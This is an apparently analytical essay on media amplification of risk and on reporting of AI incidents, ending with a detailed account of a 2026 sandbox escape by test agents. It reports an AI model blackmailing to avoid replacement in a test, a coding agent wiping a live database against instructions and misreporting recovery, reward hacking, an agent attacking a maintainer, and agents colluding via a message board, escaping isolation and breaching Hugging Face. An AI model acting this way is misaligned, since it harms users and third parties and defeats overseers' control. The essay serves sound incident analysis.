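In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) began with risk news in general instead of a list of known cases. They collected 271,854 articles published by 17 national US outlets between January 2000 and July 2021, each containing the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat" or "harm". A computer model grouped the articles into topics by which words tended to occur together, and the researchers sorted 32 of those topics into seven categories, including health, business and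 technology.

They then removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends, and found 237 days on which a category had unusually heavy coverage. To count as a signal event, a story needed at least two such days within a 30-day period, with at least 15 articles on each day.

Only fourteen events met the test, or about one every 18 months. Together they accounted for about 3% of the articles, and they stayed in the news for an average of 40 days. Five of them concerned COVID-19. Others included the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. The only one in the technology category was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Data breaches at companies such as Yahoo and Equifax received more moderate coverage. Neither swine flu in 2009 nor Ebola in 2014 met the test.

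So most news about risk isn't about great alarms. The 3% is a share of articles, though, so it doesn't mean that the press amplifies 3% of risks. The result also depends on the test. The attacks of 11 September 2001 don't appear among the fourteen as a separate event, although coverage of air safety rose by 290% after them. A concern that builds slowly over years would be unlikely to qualify, because the method removes long-term trends. Bryce and colleagues measured surges in coverage; they left out social media and did not test whether readers became more worried.

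Coverage spread from air safety to war and foreign affairs after 2001, and from disease to jobs, schools and sport in 2020. Overall risk coverage rose by 72% during the pandemic, but some health topics received less, including the opioid crisis and women's health. Bryce and colleagues called this crowding out, and believed they were the first to identify it empirically. A risk can therefore fade from the news without becoming smaller or more familiar. An AI incident that happens in the week of a war may get little attention for the same reason.

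### Crash reports and preferred remedies

The amount of coverage can't show whether the wording of a report changes what readers want done. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied this question for television news, distinguishing stories about a single event from stories that place events in a wider social context. According to von Schneidemesser and Caviola's summary of his work, single-event stories lead audiences to attribute social problems to individuals' failings and to give less weight to systemic causes.

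Goddard, Ralph and colleagues tested a similar idea in the United States in 2019 with reports of a car hitting a pedestrian. They had earlier reviewed 200 news articles about crashes and found that many used phrases such as "a pedestrian was hit", which leave out the driver. In the experiment, one group read a report in this usual style, a second read one that made the driver the subject of the sentences, and a third also got crash statistics and a description of the road. According to a Rutgers University summary (Hannigan, 2021, in *Research*), the first group tended to blame the pedestrian, and the second was much less likely to. The third group blamed the road more and was more likely to support lower speed limits and safer street design.

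Von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, randomly divided into three groups of just over 500. Each group read a different version of a story about an invented crash in which a pedestrian died. In translation, the first version's headline was "Pedestrian hit by car – dead" and the second's was "Driver hits pedestrian – dead". The third version added that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year, that the street had no crossing there and that drivers often broke the speed limit. It also left out the statement that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian.

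| Readers' answers | Usual wording | Driver as subject | Driver as subject, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility given to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility given to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility given to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence if a court convicted | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a safe-walking campaign for pedestrians | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
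| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changing the grammar alone moved between four and five percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver, but had no statistically significant effect on support for any of the three policies. Readers who also got the context were significantly more in favour of police checks and less in favour of the campaign. Support for redesigning the street rose with each version, but the researchers found none of those differences significant. They acknowledge that the effects on policy support were small compared with the effects on blame.

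Even these modest effects may not come entirely from framing. The third version gave readers new facts, and learning that a street has no crossing and too many speeding drivers is a good reason to want changes there. The groups also differed slightly in their politics. Supporters of the far-right AfD made up 19% of the third group, compared with 24% and 27% of the others, and the third group had slightly more Green voters. The researchers thought this imbalance was too small to explain the results. That is plausible for the large shifts in blame but less certain for the shifts of a few points in support for a policy.

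The German results also complicate Iyengar's contrast between blaming individuals and blaming systems. Readers given more context, including a description of the dangerous road, assigned more responsibility to other factors, and fewer of their explanations concerned bad weather or poor light. But they also blamed the driver more, and the share who thought a prison sentence appropriate rose from 13.1% to 21.4%. Only the pedestrian's share of the blame fell.

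If AI incidents work similarly, a report that explains the faulty network would not necessarily make readers lose interest in the model's behaviour. The facts in the report would probably matter more than whether the model or the company is the subject of its sentences. This is a guess based on one kind of accident and on people who had read a single short article.

### Amplified compared with what?

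To say that the public "amplifies" a risk seems to imply that the risk had a correct size and that people then exaggerated it. The sociologist Arie Rip raised this problem in an article that asked whether anyone should counteract social amplification. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* restates his question as whether the framework makes value judgements or describes objective miscalculation. An official who wants to calm people down needs to know which, since there is nothing to correct if the public simply values different things.

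The anthropologist Steve Rayner commented on a draft of the 1988 article and then published a response to it, "Muddling through metaphors to maturity", in the same issue of the journal. Bryce and colleagues count him among the critics who thought the workings of amplification needed more exploration.

Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that there is "no such thing as" a true risk as opposed to a socially distorted one. In their view, experts who count only deaths and injuries leave out real harms, such as lost trust or the unfairness of making one town bear the danger for everyone else. They therefore suggested that amplification can correct the technical estimate by bringing it closer to a fuller account of the risk. Scientists are also stations in the framework, and the case of ethylene dibromide shows that they select information too.

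This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the experts' figure is the truth, but the article applies it inconsistently. It opens by asking why "relatively minor" risks cause so much concern, and they are minor only by the experts' measure. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still starts from the same contrast. If experts have no special claim to the true size of a risk, a gap between their view and the public's doesn't show which side should change its mind.

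Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by stating what they are comparing. Bryce and colleagues compared coverage of an event with other coverage in the same category. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola compared people who had read different accounts of one crash. Neither comparison requires a correct level of concern to measure against. Researchers could likewise ask whether an AI incident worried people more in the second week than in the first, and what they had read in between. The answers would not show whether people were too worried, which would require evidence about how often agents break out and what they could do, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

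The framework is more useful for deciding what to examine than for forecasting. It directs attention to what the first investigators left out, people's trust in those in charge, and costs that fall on other industries. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public reactions. Bryce and colleagues noted that researchers still lacked clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened and had done comparatively little research on how it leads to ripple effects.

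Signal value is open to the same criticism if researchers judge it only after the event, because they can always say that an accident had high signal value if it caused an uproar and low signal value if people ignored it. A proper test would have people rate events before the coverage began. The framework lists involuntary risks among those that should worry people more, which could have led researchers to expect a bigger story from the theft of personal data from Equifax than from the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. The people whose data Equifax held had little say in the matter, while the shuttle carried a few volunteers on a mission known to be dangerous. Yet with hindsight it seems natural that *Columbia* was the bigger story.

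## AI incidents in the news and in databases, 2016 to spring 2026

Pilots can report near misses to NASA. People who wanted a similar public record of AI failures built it from news stories, because they had no such reports to draw on and, outside a few fields such as transport, no official investigations. Failures that no journalist wrote about are therefore mostly missing from the record, and for those it does include, a journalist had already chosen which cause to present.

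### From news story to database entry

Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020, hoping it would do for AI what shared accident records had done for aviation. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form. An editor decides whether the report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. If it does, the editor adds it to an existing incident or creates a new one, and records who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed.

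*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58, but these counts are a poor measure of how much press attention each incident got. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports. One of them said they stopped looking for more when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

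Entries also vary in how much harm they cover, from a shopping-centre robot that ran into one toddler to a court algorithm that scored thousands of defendants. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some entries combine several related events because journalists had already reported them as one story.

The OECD's monitor relies much less on human judgement. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority classification, so an event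 first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model writes a summary and labels from three articles, favouring the outlets that rank highest in their countries. It also compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones on file and merges any that describe the same event.

This process gives early coverage a lot of weight. The monitor writes the summary when it adds the case and collects articles for only four days. If the first stories blame a rogue model and the company publishes its investigation six weeks later, the investigation comes too late to affect the summary. The OECD warns that late articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event. It also says it does not verify the articles.

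### What the rising count measures

The OECD monitor's count rose from 92 reported incidents a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a peak of 435 for the monitor in January 2026. It also reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

Both counts are rising, but the OECD monitor's is much higher. At 324 cases a month, the monitor would log nearly 3,900 in a year, almost eleven times the other database's total for 2025. Because the underlying events are the same, the difference comes from how the two projects search for them.

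As with pilots' reports to NASA, the rise doesn't show how much harm increased. If 1,000 AI incidents happened every month in both years, and reporters covered 92 of them a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025, the count would more than triple without any change in harm. Increased coverage may explain part of the actual rise, because total AI coverage grew faster than coverage of incidents. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

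Harm from AI may have risen between 2022 and 2025, because people used AI far more and there were more opportunities for things to go wrong. Researchers can't estimate the change in harm because nobody knows what share of incidents reached the news in each year. To estimate the change in danger per use, they would also need to know how much people used these systems.

Changes in method also make the trend harder to interpret. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older cases to match. Small classification errors matter too, because about 99% of the events that the models examine are neither incidents nor hazards. If the models wrongly accepted one irrelevant event in 200 (a hypothetical rate), they would add about five false cases a day to roughly ten real ones. Intake at the human-edited database depends on how much time people have. It took in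 fewer reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

### Which risks make the news

Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, business students at George Washington University, used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by subject. The database published their analysis on its blog. Between 2015 and 2018, reports about robots and self-driving cars formed some of the most distinct groups. Stories about robot mishaps then became rarer, and by 2019 attention had moved to systems that affected more people, such as predictive policing. Reports about generative AI surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody can work out the total number of incidents from the database.

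The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's cases into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and found that some were gaining share of the coverage, some were losing it, and others came and went. A theme can lose share even as its number of reports rises. Privacy, for example, would look like a declining concern if stories about it doubled while all incident stories tripled.

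Coverage also differs between countries and political camps. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort the effects into seven kinds of risk. The model's classifications agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

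Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones. The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Risk mentioned | Share of articles in left-leaning US outlets | Share of articles in right-leaning US outlets |
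|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The percentages don't show how the articles differed in content. Right-leaning outlets gave more space to discrimination than left-leaning ones, but their examples included a Google model that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On the safety of AI systems themselves, left-leaning outlets tended to describe chatbots with crude, easily broken guardrails, and right-leaning ones described human extinction or a loss of control over civilisation. A reader worried about crude guardrails would probably want better products, while one worried about extinction might want the research to stop.

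These results are limited by uneven samples, with fewer than 500 articles in the right-leaning group and nearly 1,000 in the left-leaning group. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had listed, partly because of paywalls, so their results describe news that people can read for free. They recorded which risks each article mentioned, but not the cause it gave.

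Readers don't necessarily share the worries that get heavy press coverage. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) studied South Korea using the social amplification framework, which treats the press and the public separately. They gathered 56,468 news articles about generative AI from January 2023 to June 2024 and 68,393 of the most-liked reader comments. They then dropped comments of three words or fewer, which left 46,662 comments.

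Software grouped the texts into topics. The biggest topics in the articles were business uses, robots, chipmakers and the stock market. The biggest in the comments were short selling and comparisons of iPhones with Samsung's Galaxy phones, and computer game regulation and cryptocurrency losses ranked a little lower. The researchers then measured how closely each topic's wording resembled the definitions of 22 known risks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cybersecurity scored highest for the articles, at 0.576, but was not in the top five for the comments. Misuse scored highest for the comments, at 0.507, and job losses were in the top five for the comments but not for the articles.

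Kim and Jung concluded that the press had amplified some risks but that the effect mostly stayed within the press. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that commenters talked about different things. Similar wording doesn't show that people are worried, and a comment on a share price may reveal nothing about what its writer fears. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no objective measure of amplification and that comments under news stories are a poor sample of public opinion.

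### What news-based records can teach

The AI Incident Database was intended mainly for engineers, but the news stories it collects seldom contain enough technical detail for them. One way to get that detail is to ask the companies involved. In 2023 the database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, and by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of these reports were proactive statements by a responsible organisation. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. All five expressed an intention to learn, but none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

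In transport, by contrast, official investigators published their findings after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, in 2018. This allowed a researcher to identify 24 separate sources of risk, many of them organisational.

Richards and colleagues argue that the database is still useful as a record of how people respond to harm. In 9.4% of incidents, nobody knows who developed or deployed the system, and most of these involve deepfakes. Yet such cases make up 29% of the incidents tagged as having a response, because the editors had started tagging the reactions of victims, parents and lawmakers too. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school passed around AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police recovered no images, but the story led to new bills in the state and in Congress. Almost all of the debate was about punishing the perpetrators, and the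 bills had the same focus. Richards and colleagues note that social media platforms, which make it easy to share such images anonymously, received little attention in such cases.

Their other main finding, that having a known culprit doesn't make a response more likely, has weaker support. One organisation both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. That is 16 of the 48 incidents with a response, when about 22 would match the overall share. Chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

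Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the same database to study how harm comes about. The CSET report divides intentional harm into systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm comes from AI failures, failures of human oversight, or "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but doesn't suit its setting. Starbucks' scheduling software, for example, saved the company money by giving staff unpredictable shifts.

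In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 (45%) to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. AI failure's share of all AI harm may be different, because journalists prefer striking events to systems that quietly work badly for their surroundings. In 48 of the incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, since outsiders rarely know which model was involved. Whether the remedy should target users or developers depends on the answer.

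One incident can also involve several mechanisms. Investigators at the US road safety regulator found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. A report that the driver failed to react would be accurate, but retraining wouldn't help a driver who had less than a second.

A well-documented incident can still be hard to find if the database has no label for the reader's topic. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both collections for harm to workers. The OECD monitor had a label for workers and returned 600 US incidents from 19 months. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and found 57 incidents in the whole collection. Articles about the same event often differed in whether they presented it as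 a labour story.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots (2017)

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over a set of books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each bot. The bots first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people and then practised against each other. During this practice they earned points only for the deal they reached, not for using proper English. When the researchers let both bots keep learning, the bots' language drifted into strings such as "to me to me to me".

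By the end of July, news outlets around the world had run headlines saying that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. Many suggested that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down an AI.

The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they treated the garbled English as a defect and corrected it before the alarming headlines appeared. They kept one bot fixed while the other learned, so the learner had to stay intelligible to a partner that still used ordinary English. The garbled English was a small, harmless case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. The July headlines also left out a result more relevant to safety. Some of the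 bots had learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so that they could later pretend to concede it.

### Anthropic's blackmail test (2025)

Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs in one version of the test, it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

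The BBC ran the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed." The article explained that this was a test, but people who repeated the story often left that out, and it circulated as something an AI had done to a real engineer. Anthropic had invented the company, the engineer and the affair that the model threatened to reveal, and had built the scenario so that the model had few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement.

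The result still measures the model's propensity to blackmail in a stated set-up, and 84% is a high rate for something a model should never do. In June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several companies and found blackmail in models from each company. In that study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. So the artificial set-up may have hidden some misbehaviour as well as provoking it, although the comparison doesn't prove that the model's stated belief caused the difference.

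The blackmail happened in a test, so there was no victim to compensate and no open connection to close. The researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, which made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Readers who mistook the test for a real incident would therefore overestimate what had happened so far. The test was still the only measurement available, and readers who dismissed it as a stunt would learn nothing from it.

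### Replit's deleted database (2025)

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

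Much of the coverage described a rogue AI that disobeyed, lied and confessed. The confession was quotable, but it was poor evidence of why the incident happened, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Panic is a plausible explanation because people who delete databases often give it.

Many of the stories gave less attention to the agent's access to the live data. Software companies normally keep a separate copy of a database for development, so that a mistake there can't affect customers. Lemkin's "freeze" was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and live databases, easier restoration from backups, and a mode in which users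 could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Most of these repairs would protect customers from a careless agent and also from human mistakes, like that of the GitLab engineer who deleted the wrong files in 2017. They were probably the right ones to make first. But they don't address why the agent ignored a clear instruction or gave its user false information about recovery. An agent that does either could cause trouble in places that a separate database doesn't protect, such as a customer's email.

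### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer (2026)

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post about him that attributed the rejection to insecurity and a wish to "protect his little fiefdom".

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, later included the case in a study of scheming by AI agents, where it received the highest score of any incident. When the *Guardian* reported on the study, it wrote that the agent had tried to shame "its human controller". *Controller Error*, a post on a personal blog, objected that Shambaugh had never controlled the agent. He was a stranger to it, and the think tank's study had carefully distinguished him from the person who deployed it. The blogger reported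 the mistake to the newspaper, which had not corrected it when the post appeared. (The blogger drafted the post with the help of AI models, one of which had at first agreed that the case wasn't in the study.)

Confusing the two men turned the incident into a story about a machine rebelling against its master and left out the operator. *Controller Error* argues that this misdirects policy, because the natural response to a rogue AI is to restrict what models can do. If the problem is an operator who set up an agent and left it unattended, the response is instead to make operators liable and require platforms to trace agents back to them.

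The blogger is right about the mistake but replaces one single-cause explanation with another. If the agent acted outside its instructions and its deployer's intentions, as the study said, its conduct still needs explaining. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the attack, but had given it a file of standing instructions that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. Those instructions, which were part of the agent's harness, may have made an attack more likely without anyone asking for one. Somebody could test this by giving the same model the same rejection many times, with and without the file. Without such a test, people can argue indefinitely about whether the attack was the agent's doing or the operator's.

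The agent posted an apology and the contribution stayed rejected, but very little was fixed. The next maintainer to receive such an attack may still be unable to find out who is behind it.

### Anecdotes as evidence

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers wondered if she had coined a word, but she might have noticed water and then a bird. A single episode can't show which explanation is right, and researchers who had grown fond of the animals tended to choose the more exciting one.

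They thought research on scheming had some of the same faults. It relied on striking examples, often lacked a control condition, and described models in terms of wants and beliefs without a theory to justify this. They wanted researchers to state their hypotheses and to show how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions. They did not claim that scheming was impossible or not worth studying.

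An anecdote can reveal a hazard, as pilots' reports to NASA do, even if it can't show how common the hazard is. The Replit incident is good evidence that an AI agent can delete a live database after being told to leave it alone. Replit would have been foolish to wait until someone had measured reliably how often this happens before separating development databases from live ones.

Researchers have also begun to produce the kind of numbers the critics asked for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports how often OpenAI models covertly broke rules in 26 tests, before and after training meant to prevent it. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models broke the rules less when they reasoned that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

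Critics and defenders of scheming research could probably agree that the Replit case lacks a failure rate. Nobody has published how many other users told the agent to leave their data alone, or how often it obeyed. The news coverage would have looked the same whether the agent disobeyed in one in ten such conversations or one in ten million. But the first rate would have meant the model needed urgent retraining, while at the second Replit could reasonably have put most of its effort into protecting the databases.

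## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, May to August 2026

The Replit incident involved one agent and one user. A year later, in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, within a scope that OpenAI had agreed to.

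### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with attacks.

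Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach an internal package server, which could download software from the internet.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents.

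### From a note in May to a break-in in July

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

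By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the server that gave them access to the internet, and they used the board to share what they learned. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its dates from a conference talk by OpenAI.

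On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The run's agents kept going for another week, until their traffic overloaded the server and took it down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and reported the flaw to the server software's developer. It also rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

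By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had started a new board. Between 11 and 13 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker's model could have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one with none. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

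OpenAI's staff stopped the tests on 19 July because of an alert about agents attacking the company's own systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had used them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

### The agents' part

OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to a good score become more likely. If a task is broken and an agent succeeds by working around the fault, training can strengthen the habit of working around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the timestamp and got a good score.

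OpenAI searched its records after the incident and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the persistent model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. One would expect both increases if the model were learning the behaviour from the scores. Retraining the model without those scores would test this more directly.

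The agents' persistence mattered most on tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which means agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

This suggests that agents looked for help mainly when they were stuck. But being stuck also kept them running longer, and OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board, so the effect of being stuck is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning more.

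Some of the 198 tasks that no model had solved may be very hard but possible. But METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken through the intended weakness, which is more than the 22% left unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or some of the "solved" tasks may be impossible ones on which an agent cheated, since OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

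Removing the impossible tasks would probably have kept many agents off the board. But customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without realising it, so how an agent behaves when stuck would still matter.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others apparently never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. That rate better indicates how readily such agents would join an attack already under way, because these agents clearly had the chance to join.

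The 700 agents involved in the intrusion didn't make 700 independent decisions, because they read each other's messages and a few coordinators handed out work. Their number is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would start an intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

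Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's researchers looked for agents that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise, and found none in the transcripts they checked. In the invented parcel-firm case, by contrast, the agent had some reason to think every machine it reached was a dummy.

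A few agents refused to take part, and others objected only to particular tactics. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

### The infrastructure's part

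The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but the sandboxes all connected to one package server, and OpenAI had given many of the agents the same login details for it. Agents built the first message board by writing files where other agents would look, which did not require a security flaw.

The agents had to exploit flaws to reach the internet, and some of those flaws were previously unknown, so "misconfiguration" is at best a partial description. Nobody at OpenAI had forgotten to close a connection, although OpenAI did choose to share a server between agents that were supposed to be isolated. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the route by which agents had taken control of the server, but by 8 July agents were using a different route to the internet. As with the Therac-25, repairing one fault gave little protection while others remained.

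OpenAI also ran the tests without several safeguards that it uses in its products. It had a good reason to turn off the filters, since a model that can't answer dangerous questions will look less capable than it is. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which could have been done without blocking anything. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it didn't use them on these tests.

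OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate what monitoring would have achieved in July, because OpenAI had since used its knowledge of the incident to get better at detecting this behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the run.

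### The organisation's part

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response to the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But one team had noticed the board in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had also identified it. Like United's warning in 1974, the information didn't reach the people who could have used it, in this case before they restarted the tests.

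The decision on 27 June may have seemed reasonable to the people who made it. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a network scan by one of them looks much less abnormal than the same scan from a payroll system. Responsibility was also unclear. Security staff could fix a compromised server, but alignment researchers also needed to be involved when agents cooperated across separate tests to get around their limits. OpenAI has acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident.

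OpenAI wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight are a reason to be cautious about saying what people should have done, at least after the sighting in May, which looks more ominous to anyone who knows what happened in July. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because responders already had evidence that agents had taken control of a shared server and didn't need to predict that they might.

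The warning that OpenAI missed in late May was also a chance to change the agents themselves. The persistent model learned some of its habits while it had access to the message board and the unauthorised internet connection. If OpenAI had closed both before that model's training began on 11 June, it would have fixed an infrastructure failure and might also have produced a model less inclined to look for such openings.

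### A hundredfold difference in propensity

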